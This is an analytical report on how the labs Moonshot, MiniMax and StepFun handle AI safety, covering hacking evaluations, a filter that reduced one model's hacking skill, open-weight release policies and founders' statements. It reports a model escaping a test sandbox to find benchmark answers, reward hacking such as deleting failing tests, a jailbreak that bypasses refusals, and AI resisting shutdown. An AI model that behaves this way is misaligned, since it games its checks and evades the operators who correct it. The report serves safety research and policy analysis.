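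K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Even a low rate can matter, because an attacker can try again. If the rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attackers would find it harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted way in. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team.

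K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from trying to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations during the tests. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The comparison with those models is therefore less reassuring than the scores suggest, because a criminal may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

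Better refusals would have helped on Moonshot's own service, where the company controls the model, but much less with the downloadable version, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. For open weights, limiting a dangerous ability before release is a more robust protection, and for K3 that would have meant delaying the weights. Neither the launch post nor the model card mentions any test result that would have led Moonshot to delay them.

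UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment of K3 preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for the other models. UK AISI planned to test K3 more broadly once the weights were public.

### The sandbox incident

Two weeks after the government test, K3 was in the news for escaping a sandbox, an environment where testers can run a model isolated from other systems. The American firm Frontier Security had built the sandbox with free software from UK AISI. K3 found a way to reach information outside the sandbox but didn't try to break into other companies' websites, according to the Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026).

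UK AISI, which had no part in the test, disputed Frontier Security's account. It said the firm's configuration of the software had caused the problem and that the firm had offered no evidence for its claims. If UK AISI is right, the incident may show little more than that K3 will take advantage of a configuration mistake. That could still be dangerous in an agent, since real computer systems are full of such mistakes. But the press accounts don't mention whether the testers had told K3 to stay inside, so it is hard to tell whether K3 disobeyed an instruction.

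Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that K3 lacked guardrails and was "a very good hacking model". This mainly concerns misuse rather than loss of control.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reported in the preceding weeks that their models, like K3, had escaped test environments, and some of the American models had gone on to hack outside organisations. An outside firm, rather than Moonshot, disclosed K3's escape. Moonshot didn't immediately comment to Bloomberg or to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Standard as *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*.

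### Loss of control

The joint government test measured what K3 could do when people told it to attack. Loss of control also depends on what a model does without such an order, and on whether it accepts correction. Attack ability still matters, because a system that can't break into a computer will find it harder to escape from its operators. K3's one complete takeover suggests that it has some of that ability against weak defences, but is almost no evidence of whether K3 would use it against its operators' wishes.

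Testers would need a different kind of test to find that out. For instance, they could order an agent to stop halfway through a task, or let it discover that its operators plan to replace it, then check whether it obeys and reports honestly on what it has done. They would also need to know whether the model detects that it is being tested, since it might behave better when it does.

One outside audit, Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), examined misalignment, honesty, awareness of evaluations, persuasion, refusals, dangerous knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks in K3. It compared two versions of the model. One ran on Moonshot's own service with reasoning on and a content filter. The other ran from the published weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no content filter.

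Testing the published weights makes sense, because Moonshot can't control how people run them. But the comparison changes the host, the reasoning and the filter at once. If the second version behaves worse, the cause may be the missing filter, or K3 may make poorer decisions when it doesn't reason first. Separating these explanations would require running the published weights with reasoning on and no filter, which is also the setup a capable attacker would most likely use.

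Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, addressed the danger the two governments had measured. The company announced in October that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The change did not affect copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

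## Kimi K3.1 Pro: reducing hacking ability before release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The company said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking before letting people download it. It published scores for the model with and without this change, along with a policy on how good at hacking its open models may be. K3's launch post and model card had contained nothing comparable.

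### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot described reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. Maier recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that as this training grew, the model also became steadily better at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it hacking, and traced the skill to security-related material at two stages of training.

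Moonshot removed security-related texts from mid-training, in which a developer continues a model's general training on selected material, such as computer code. It also removed security tasks from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, but kept the general coding tasks. Because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, this filtering probably couldn't erase the hacking knowledge already in K3.

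Teaching the model to refuse would not have been enough. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a later paper from the safety organisation FAR.AI, showed that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used a simple workaround. A skill the model never learned is harder to extract. But the removal Moonshot announced covers only hacking, so refusals may be the model's main protection against people who want help with a chemical or biological weapon.

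### What the filter achieved

Moonshot measured the effect on xdev-bench-hard, a test it built from real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint. It must write an attack that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment, and retrieve a secret string to prove the attack worked. It gets up to three attempts, with no strict limit on time or on how much text it generates, according to Antipov's *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (2026).

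| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the filter (unreleased) | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The filter lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3. Without the filter the gain would have been 57.2 points, so the filter removed about a sixth of it. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

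Moonshot says the remaining gain is large because hacking draws on general skills. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find a bug and keep working through many failed attempts has most of what it needs to write an attack, even if it was never trained on one. If that is right, filtering will achieve less as models improve at ordinary programming, and developers could not cut hacking ability much further without also making the model worse at programming.

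The third column of the table is inferred from the four percentages, which all match a test of 21 tasks to the decimal. A multiple of 21 would fit equally well. If there were only 21 tasks, the filtered build solved just two fewer than the unfiltered one. If two equally capable builds differed on only two tasks, the unfiltered one would win both by luck a quarter of the time. The improvement over K3 is much more certain, because a ten-task lead, with no tasks that only K3 solved, would arise by luck only about once in a thousand times. If the test has several hundred tasks, the evidence for the filter's effect is strong too.

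The score of 81% reflects a serious ability, because the flaws were real and the programs' defences were on. But real attackers seldom start with a hint about where the flaw is, and they may not have the source code, so the score doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro can break into eight out of ten programs. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that the unfiltered version could defeat almost any security measure given enough time.

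Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, independently scored K3.1 Pro at 64 on its Cyber Index at launch, up from 41 for K3, as Franzen reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). This supports Moonshot's account of a large gain over K3, but it can't confirm the effect of the filter, because nobody outside Moonshot has the unfiltered version. On Moonshot's test, the filter moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also an open model, to just below it. DeepSeek's model scored 57 on the Cyber Index, so K3.1 Pro ranks above it there even with the filter.

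### The release policy

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It compares its models with the best from any developer, including closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also wants hacking ability to spread gradually, so that defenders can use it. The policy therefore limits an open model's hacking ability at any given time, but allows the level available to everyone to keep rising.

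This policy is close to a threshold commitment. It identifies a danger and a condition, and implies that Moonshot would hold back the weights of a model that met the condition. Moonshot also acted on the policy by filtering the model before release. But it named no test or level of danger as binding for future models, and "aim" is weaker than "will". If Moonshot released a later Kimi model that beat every closed model at hacking, it could still say that it had tried. On the four-step scale, the policy is a statement about misuse (step 2) with part of what step 4 requires.

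Moonshot used its own test, which outsiders can't check, to compare K3.1 Pro with the frontier. Its commercial interest in releasing models gives it a reason to find that they are behind the frontier. This needn't involve dishonesty, since a developer can choose among several reasonable tests. The two rankings of K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash show how much that choice can matter. Moonshot could easily fix this by agreeing to accept the judgement of an outside tester, such as the British and American institutes that examined K3 in July.

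The more serious weakness is that the limit moves whenever rivals advance. Suppose a closed model released in January can break into a well-defended hospital network. By April, Moonshot could release an open model almost as good and stay within the limit, because it would still be behind a closed model that had been public for three months. The policy would not require Moonshot to check whether hospitals could now withstand such an attack. One careless release by any company would raise Moonshot's limit, and under the policy no level of ability is too dangerous to release if another company has released it first.

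There is still a good argument for a relative limit. Attackers will use the best tool they can get, so an open model that is worse than the tools they already have adds little danger, and withholding it mainly hurts honest users. This argument works well when the comparison is with another open model, but less well when it is with a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can watch for attacks and suspend the accounts behind them. A criminal who can't use the best closed model for long may gain a great deal from an open model that is slightly worse.

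The policy restrains Moonshot only if its models get close to the frontier, which may happen soon. At launch, K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If hacking ability follows from general programming skill, as Moonshot believes, a future Kimi model could lead in both, and the company would have to choose between following its policy and releasing the model.

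The Chinese government may set a firmer limit. A week before the launch, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Baptista reported it. If the final rules cover open weights, Moonshot will have to comply with them as well as with its own policy.

### Weights that nobody can recall

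When a developer finds that a model on its own servers is dangerous, it can add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off. It can't do any of this to copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. It can publish a safer version, but the people most likely to misuse the old one have no reason to upgrade. It also doesn't know who they are, because it has no record of how people use those copies.

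Any mistake in testing before release is therefore permanent, which changes how long a developer should wait. Let *B* be the benefit users lose during a delay, *p* the chance that testers find a serious danger in that time, and *H* the harm that holding the weights back would then prevent. Waiting is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than *B*. If *p* is 2%, *H* has to be more than 50 times *B*. *H* is much smaller for a hosted model, because the developer can prevent most of the harm by withdrawing the model after launch.

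Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after launching the model on its own service. Outsiders could test the model in that time, but FAR.AI didn't publish its findings on the model's safeguards until 9 November, five days after the weights became public.

Defenders benefit when a released model can't be withdrawn. A hospital that uses an open model to check its software doesn't depend on a foreign company that might raise its prices or cut off access. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own code, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The danger from a particular model may also shrink with time, as defenders get better tools and fix the flaws it can exploit. This argument applies better to hacking than to biological weapons, because software companies can send out a fix in days and nobody can do the same for the human body. It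 applies least well to those neglected old systems, whose owners are slow to install fixes.

Defenders also don't need everything attackers need. They have to find and repair flaws, and a working attack is useful to them mainly as proof that a flaw is real. The best filter would leave the model good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. A single score on xdev-bench-hard can't show whether Moonshot's filter does that, because the hint helps the model find the flaw.

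The other large gap concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of data. Antipov points out that nobody knows how hard it would be to restore the lost ability this way. It may be fairly easy, because K3.1 Pro kept the general skills that hacking relies on, and anyone can collect public writing about software flaws. A Chinese security team also reported that further training raised DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's score on a different hacking test by nearly 60%, according to 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！* (2026).

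K3.1 Pro's size offers some protection. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far too much for a home computer, as 问舟 notes in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). Fine-tuning a model usually takes even more memory than running it. These memory requirements rule out most amateurs, but not governments or criminals who can rent servers. Once one group succeeds, it can share the altered weights with others.

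Moonshot had both versions of the model, so it could have tested this before 4 November by fine-tuning the filtered one on security data and reporting how much computing power it took to get from 81% back to 90.5%. If that computing power cost a few thousand dollars, the filter would stop hardly anyone with the means to run the model, but if it cost millions, the filter would be a real obstacle to most criminals.

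### What a statement about loss of control would need

Moonshot set out to reduce the harm from people who want to use the model to break into computers, so it tests the model by telling it to attack and measuring how often the attacks succeed. The filter may make it a little harder for the model to escape from its operators, but it doesn't directly affect whether the model would try.

A comparable statement about loss of control would describe how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack. An obvious starting point is K3's disputed sandbox escape in August, when the model went online to find a benchmark's answers, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot could give K3.1 Pro a thousand tasks that are easier to complete by leaving the sandbox, tell it plainly to stay inside, and publish how often it leaves and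 whether it admits doing so.

The company could then compare two versions of the model, as it did for hacking, one with a change in training meant to prevent the behaviour and one without. The launch post mentions a shared platform for checking the quality of the environments in which the model practises, which may be a suitable tool for this work. A faulty environment can teach a model to cheat by rewarding it for doing so, and the model may keep cheating after training. Moonshot presents the platform as a way to get predictable returns from its computing power, but could also use it to find and remove tasks that reward the model for getting round its limits.

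Moonshot's release policy compares a model with its rivals. That makes some sense for misuse, because an attacker who has a better tool doesn't need a worse one. But a model that resists correction adds to the danger no matter how badly other companies' models behave, so a policy on loss of control would need a fixed limit instead. For example, Moonshot could commit to withholding the weights if the model disobeys an order to stop in more than one in a thousand trials.

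## MiniMax: its founder's unease, its releases and its prospectus

MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash and advertised its skill at hacking four days before Moonshot announced that it had made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at it. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, mostly talks about the danger that one company or country might keep AGI for itself. The company's plainest remarks about AI doing harm on its own come from one of his researchers, Olive Song, who said in an interview that a model can't be allowed to do dangerous things just to reach its goal.

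### The 2025 keynote

Yan gave a keynote, "Everyone's AI", on the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to the English transcript from MiniMax (2025), he told the audience that AI was improving rapidly with no ceiling in sight and that AGI would become a reality. He didn't define AGI. He then asked whether anyone would monopolise AI, and gave three reasons to think not:

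1. Developers train models for different aims, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination, so different kinds of model will coexist.
2. Advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any one of them to dominate.
3. Open models are quickly catching up with closed ones.

He also argued that running a leading model had become about ten times cheaper in a year, and he expected another tenfold drop within a year or two. He thought the cost of training a single model would not rise much, so companies with less computing power could keep up by designing better experiments.

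Yan concluded that AGI should belong to everyone. In MiniMax's transcript, AGI "must serve the many, not the few". In TMTPOST's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025), he says that it will serve the broader public. The transcript's wording is a demand, so unlike the prediction in TMTPOST, it allows for the possibility that AGI will serve only a few.

Concentration of power is a serious danger, because whoever had sole control of AI that could do most human work might dominate everyone else. But Yan's first two reasons don't rule it out, since one company could train many models with different strengths and sell them as a team. His third reason is better, though it holds only while companies like MiniMax keep giving away their best work.

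Yan also told the audience that MiniMax's models were helping to build better ones, and that AI supported or generated more than 70% of the company's code. This weakens his case, because if better AI speeds up AI research, the leader would achieve more in each successive three months. A company that stayed three months behind could then fall further behind in ability.

In a later talk at the Shanghai Forum, MiniMax vice president Xue (2026) said the number of companies able to launch frontier models was shrinking, and predicted that a high single-digit number would lead the field. People everywhere could use their models, but a few executives would still decide how those models behave.

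### What Hinton said at the same conference

Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings Yang Zhilin had been asked about in 2024, also spoke at the Shanghai conference. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either get rid of it or make sure it never wants to kill them. Hinton thought AI was too useful for people to give up, so they would have to learn how to make it safe. He expected AI agents to try to survive and gain more control, since both help with almost any goal. He also doubted that people could rely on switching off a system cleverer than they are, because it could persuade them not to.

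Yan also mentioned Hinton, but only when recalling his own start in deep learning, around the time of Hinton's work on AlexNet, an image-recognition system. He didn't respond to Hinton's warning. His keynote doesn't fit on the four-step scale, because monopoly is neither misuse nor loss of control.

Preventing a monopoly could make loss of control more likely. If each developer of very advanced AI had a 1% chance of losing control of it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of eight developers would lose control would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. But several comparable systems might help people contain one that went wrong, an option they wouldn't have under a monopoly. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether a single system could do irreparable damage before anyone could use the others against it.

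Hinton suggested a form of sharing that avoids this problem. He thought the techniques for making AI benevolent might be largely separate from those for making it more intelligent, so countries could share the former without revealing how to make AI more intelligent. He proposed an international network of safety institutes to work on these techniques. MiniMax could contribute to such work without releasing any models.

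### A little fear before a model exists

In December 2025, Yan reportedly told Luo Yonghao, an entrepreneur who hosts a Chinese interview show, that successful models slightly scare their makers before the models exist. The original Chinese wording matters because the English "scare" could mean anything from nervousness to dread.

The remark is unlikely to be a safety warning because it was made before the model existed, so its makers couldn't have been reacting to anything it had done. They may fear how powerful it will be, or they may be nervous about using a large part of their computing budget on a design that could fail. The word "successful" fits the second reading better, because it makes the remark sound like advice that a plan is probably too modest if it frightens nobody.

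Either way, Yan named no harm, and his remark doesn't imply any precaution. If the size of a planned model frightened him, it didn't deter him. At the company's half-year results call in August 2026, MiniMax said its next large model would have about 3 trillion parameters and get more reinforcement learning and more training on long tasks, according to 每日经济新闻's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026).

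### AI that builds better AI

In late January 2026 Yan told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that the next breakthrough would be AI that could do the work of an AI researcher, including exploring and learning by itself. He said some people in the industry expected a disruptive advance in 2027. He also said that AGI, once achieved, was bound to be infrastructure for all humanity. He didn't mention that the breakthrough he predicted might make AI harder to control.

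Xue explained in more detail how MiniMax thinks about this. He said the company had always defined AGI as an agent that can pass a generalised Turing test, meaning that it can match people in images, video and sound as well as in language. He described five levels of progress:

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| L1 | Chat and answer simple questions |
| L2 | Reason before answering |
| L3 | Plan a task and deliver the finished result |
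| L4 | Innovate |
| L5 | Run a complex organisation, like the chief executive of a large group |

Xue said an L4 model would first help develop its successor. The better successor would then speed up work on the next model. He called this a "self-recursive effect" and thought the industry had already passed the threshold for it in coding at the end of 2025. He called it "very exciting" and expected office work to follow within one or two years.

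Xue began the talk with an AI-generated picture of a huge tsunami heading for a shore where many people hadn't noticed it. Xue used the picture to explain why MiniMax was excited to be in the industry, rather than to introduce catastrophic risk.

Xue also said that MiniMax's mission was to share the benefits of AI with everyone, not to become a "super-intelligent machine or system". A company that uses each model to build a better one could still build superintelligence without making it a mission, and Xue named no level at which MiniMax would stop. The forum edited his talk from a recording without his review, so the wording may not be exact.

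By December 2026, self-improvement had become a selling point. In its launch post for M4, MiniMax said the model was at the frontier of Chinese and open-source AI on tasks including domain knowledge, "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and chip design. Moonshot had promoted Kimi K3 in much the same way.

### Open until AGI

On 3 November 2026 the British investment trust Scottish Mortgage, a MiniMax shareholder, released a podcast interview with Yan. According to 字母榜, he said MiniMax intended to keep releasing its models openly until AGI was achieved. This time he said that to count as AGI, AI must be able to develop new theories and scientific breakthroughs must depend mainly on it. This test is stricter than Xue's, which an AI could pass by conversing well, even if it had never discovered anything.

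Yan promised that MiniMax would keep releasing models until they reached a very high level of ability. This is almost the reverse of a threshold commitment, which would specify the abilities that would lead MiniMax to withhold a model. A model slightly below the level Yan described could be very good at science, including the parts of biology that help with making weapons. 字母榜's account mentions no exception for such a model and no question from the interviewer about danger.

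The promise may also mean that MiniMax will stop releasing its models once it has AGI. But Yan said in the same interview that AGI is too important to belong to any single company, country or organisation. Keeping the weights of an AGI would give MiniMax the kind of control he objects to, but if it published them, nobody could recall them. A compromise would be to let everyone use AGI through a service monitored for misuse, and to put the weights under the control of several countries or institutions.

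Yan also wants agents to set their own goals during long tasks and check their own results. In an ordinary task this may only mean dividing the work into steps. But if an agent judges its own success, people have one fewer chance to notice that it has gone wrong.

He had good reasons for openness. Outside developers improve the models and find new uses for them, and companies and governments can run them on their own machines without sending data to anyone else. He said people had downloaded H3, MiniMax's video model, about 25 million times in a month and had built about 300 other models from it in its first two weeks. One of these, by the American company fal.ai, can make five seconds of video in three seconds.

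These figures also show how quickly an open model spreads beyond its developer's control. Faster video generation makes some misuse easier, such as impersonating someone in a live call.

According to 钛媒体's *下跌周期中的MinMax*, MiniMax requires written permission for commercial products that use H3 and earn more than $20 million a year, and it offers the component that interprets complex combinations of text, images and other input only through its own service. Both restrictions protect MiniMax's business, but they show that the company can attach conditions to a release and hold back part of a system, and it could do the same with a dangerous ability.

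Yan has also tied his own pay to AGI, telling staff in a July 2026 letter that he would take no salary until MiniMax achieved it. He also promised shares worth 4% of the company to employees over four years and 1% to a fund for open-source communities, according to 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax闫俊杰：不再从公司领取薪酬 直到公司实现AGI* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak* that the company's shares had fallen 80% from their peak. The letter was meant to show commitment to the long-term goal, but the condition on Yan's salary does not depend on how carefully MiniMax reaches AGI.

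### What "alignment" means at MiniMax

Song, a senior researcher, works on reinforcement learning and model evaluation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence with Everyone* (2026) combines a talk she gave in New York with a longer interview. In the talk she presented four strengths of MiniMax M2, an open-weight model for coding and office tasks. They were coding, long tasks, adapting to different software, and working in teams of agents, and did not include safety.

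In the interview, however, she named "human alignment" as an important focus for M2's successors. She said a model can't "just grow on its own" and do dangerous things to achieve its final goal if it is to be both productive and safe. She was describing reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to delete the tests that fail. Song said models in reinforcement learning try their best to "hack a lot of things".

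MiniMax relies partly on its own software developers to prevent this. They help define the training tasks, identify which behaviour they would trust, and score the model's work. Alignment here means that the model behaves as an expert user expects.

That is a sensible approach for a coding assistant, because safety and usefulness mostly go together. An agent that wipes a customer's database, for example, is dangerous and useless. The approach is weaker when a dangerous shortcut produces a good result that the expert can't distinguish from honest work, because the expert then rewards the shortcut and the model may learn to hide it. This becomes more likely as models do work that experts can't fully check.

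Yan used "alignment" differently in his keynote. His "alignment objectives" were the qualities that distinguish one company's models from another's, such as imagination or emotional intelligence. Safety researchers who worry about loss of control use "alignment" to mean whether an AI's aims match what people want, including when nobody is watching. Song's usage is much closer to theirs than Yan's.

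Of these MiniMax statements, her remark also comes closest to step 3 of the scale. The danger she described comes from the model's pursuit of a goal, not from a malicious user. Her remark falls just short because she didn't suggest that people might be unable to correct or stop the model.

Song also said MiniMax tests models for safety before releasing them. It has internal benchmarks for what she called "sensitive safety", which probably means forbidden or offensive content, and "alignment safety". One or two weeks before a launch, the company tests the model on a larger scale and does more alignment training. She gave no scores and didn't say what result would delay a launch.

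Two weeks could be long enough to look for rare failures. To be 95% confident that an agent takes a dangerous shortcut in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers need to see none in about 30,000 independent tasks. MiniMax trained M4 with on the order of a million sandboxes, so it has the equipment to run that many tasks, but recognising a dangerous shortcut is harder than running them.

Another of Song's stories shows why that is hard. While training an earlier model, M1, her team noticed that its accuracy had stopped rising, so they checked the model layer by layer and found that the calculations weren't precise enough. Reward hacking can be harder to notice than a problem like this because it raises the model's score.

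When the interviewer asked about safety after open weights are released, Song said frankly that people could do things with the model that MiniMax couldn't control, and "I don't know how we handle that". She pointed to laws and shared moral standards, but neither will stop a determined criminal. She was speaking as a researcher, so her answer doesn't commit MiniMax to anything.

### Hacking ability as a selling point

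MiniMax's next generation of models could do more on their own. M3, released in June 2026, can operate a desktop computer. In its launch post, MiniMax described training the model with simulated developers who change their requirements, switch tasks and correct its mistakes. This gives M3 practice in accepting ordinary correction, and MiniMax could use the same simulator to test whether it obeys an order to stop.

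When M3.1 Flash followed on 19 October, MiniMax advertised a "generational leap" in several abilities, including cybersecurity. The model scored 82% on CyberGym, according to 财经网's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强，速度提升3倍，价格降低70%* (2026), which carried the company's publicity. In CyberGym, a model receives the code of a real program and a description of a known flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. MiniMax's own security experts also judged M3.1 Flash strong at finding and repairing flaws, analysing malicious code and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

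MiniMax had therefore tested one of the main abilities that a frontier safety framework covers, but it presented the results as a reason to buy the model. In its publicity, MiniMax doesn't mention how the model responds when someone asks for help attacking a system without its owner's permission.

The model is also cheap. Running an agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost 14 yuan, or about $2, at the launch price. The low price helps a small company check its software, but it also lets an attacker make hundreds of attempts for the price of a laptop.

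M3.1 Flash may still be much less dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Triggering a known flaw usually just crashes a program, while Moonshot's test required a working attack that ran code of the model's choice. The two scores aren't comparable, so we can't tell from them which company had more reason to hold its model back. But Moonshot treated hacking ability as something to reduce before releasing the weights, while MiniMax treated it as progress.

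In November MiniMax published a post titled "Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model". Cryptanalysis is the breaking of codes and ciphers. It helps defenders find weak encryption before criminals do, but how much it helps depends on whether the researchers warn the encryption's users before publishing.

M4 came out in early December with 2.74 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). It is probably the model MiniMax had been calling M3 Pro. The company planned to release the weights a few weeks after launch, as 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported. That gives outsiders time to test M4 while MiniMax can still decide not to release the weights.

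They have at least one claim to look into. Antipov wrote in the headline of a 4 December report that MiniMax had created an AI so dangerous that it attacked its own developers. The report's summary is about M4's speed on Huawei chips, and a headline is weak evidence for such a serious claim. If the developers had told M4 to attack their systems as a test, the episode would show its hacking ability. If M4 attacked them against instructions, it would be a warning sign of loss of control, especially if they had trouble stopping it. And if MiniMax disclosed the episode itself, that would count against its reputation for silence.

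| Date | Statement | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Yan's keynote: AGI must serve the many | None, because the danger is monopoly |
| December 2025 | Yan to Luo Yonghao, as reported: successful models scare their makers a little | None, because it names no harm |
| January 2026 | Yan to Global Times: AI researchers are the next breakthrough | None |
| February 2026 | Song: a model might do dangerous things to reach its goal | Just short of step 3, loss of control |
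| February 2026 | Song: MiniMax can't control what people do with open weights | Nearest to step 2, misuse, but names no specific harm |
| July 2026 | Xue: models are starting to improve their successors | None, because he presents it as good news |
| October 2026 | Publicity for M3.1 Flash: strong at penetration testing | None, because it presents the ability as a benefit |
| November 2026 | Yan's podcast: open models until AGI | None |

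The dates for Song and Xue are those of publication.

### Companion apps and the prospectus

MiniMax's first consumer product was Glow, an app for chatting with virtual companions. Yan said the company built it to test its models, and it quickly gained millions of users. Talkie now offers something similar. Song, who doesn't work on role-play, said MiniMax believes AI companionship will be important in people's social lives.

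Companion apps can harm people in ways that have little to do with hacking or weapons. A character may talk to a child about sex or encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. Starting in 2024, American families sued Character.AI, which makes a rival app, over harm to teenagers, including deaths. A content filter may catch an explicit message, but it can't easily detect that a lonely user has become dependent, because each message may be harmless on its own.

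These harms are serious, but they aren't catastrophic in the sense of mass death. Attachment to an AI could still make loss of control more likely. Hinton worried that a clever AI would talk people out of switching it off, and people may be easier to persuade if they are attached to it.

Harm to users also belongs in a prospectus, where a company warns investors about anything that could seriously reduce the value of their shares, such as lawsuits or new regulations. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in September 2025, alleging that its video generator Hailuo copied their characters. A case like that could cost the company a great deal of money, so investors need to know about it whether or not they care about AI safety.

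A prospectus is poorly suited to covering catastrophic risk. A disaster that killed a large part of humanity would wipe out MiniMax's shareholders, but also people who had invested elsewhere, so the risk gives investors little reason to prefer another company. Few investors would be left to complain that they hadn't been warned. Omitting loss of control from a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the founder doesn't believe in it, and mentioning it isn't strong evidence of concern, because lawyers often list remote dangers to protect the company from later claims.

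A smaller failure of control would be more relevant to investors. If a MiniMax agent ignored a customer's instructions and destroyed the customer's records, the company could be sued for damages and lose business. A risk factor about agents acting without permission would be more informative than a general warning that AI is dangerous, especially if it included the company's safeguards against such actions.

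Filings after the January 2026 listing are a better place to look for such a warning than the prospectus. In the first half of 2025, MiniMax earned about 30% of its revenue from selling its models to developers and businesses, and most of the rest from consumer products. 钛媒体 reports that the business share was 63% a year later. An error by a consumer chatbot usually harms the person using it, but an agent with access to a company's computers can damage systems that many other people depend on.

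## StepFun: a roadmap to self-improving agents

StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, predicted in September 2025 that AI agents would work for longer, move into the physical world and evolve by themselves. People who worry about losing control of AI fear much the same combination. There is no known statement by Jiang about that danger. StepFun came closest to a warning in July 2026, when its chairman, Yin Qi, asked who controls agents and who is responsible for what they do.

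### From single-mode models to a world model

Jiang expects to reach AGI in stages, each of which widens what one model can handle. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-mode | Handle one kind of data | Transcribe speech |
| Multimodal | Handle several kinds of data together | Answer a written question about a photo |
| Combined understanding and generation | Interpret and produce images, as well as text, in one model | Study a photo of a room and draw the room from the doorway |
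| World model | Predict how a scene will change, including in response to the model's own actions | Foresee that a cup will fall if a robot pulls the tablecloth |

Developers have often used one model to interpret pictures and another to draw them. Jiang wanted a single model to do both, so that its pictures would be meaningful and fit their context (Zhang, 2025, *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments*). He considered this crucial for a world model, which has to understand a scene before it can generate what happens next. He didn't define AGI, but said that combining forms of intelligence such as visual and spatial would ultimately lead to it.

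A world model, which lets an AI predict the results of its actions, could make AI safer or more dangerous. A robot that can foresee an accident can avoid it. But prediction also helps an AI plan, and an AI with the wrong aims could plan for people's attempts to stop it.

Yin adds hardware to the roadmap. He thinks AGI requires AI in phones, cars and robots. Jiang had already said phones and AI glasses were critical because they collect data about a user's surroundings.

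Jiang's best-known remark from that May 2025 interview, "We have no fear", was about StepFun's prospects, though out of context it sounds like a dismissal of AI's dangers. He went on to say that the path to AGI was clearer than ever and that he was confident StepFun could build the models it needed. The rest of the interview was about products, competitors and what he had learned from DeepSeek's success, so the remark is no evidence of what he thinks about catastrophic risk. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, by contrast, was talking about a threat to humanity when he said that people can't stagnate out of fear.

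### The September 2025 speech

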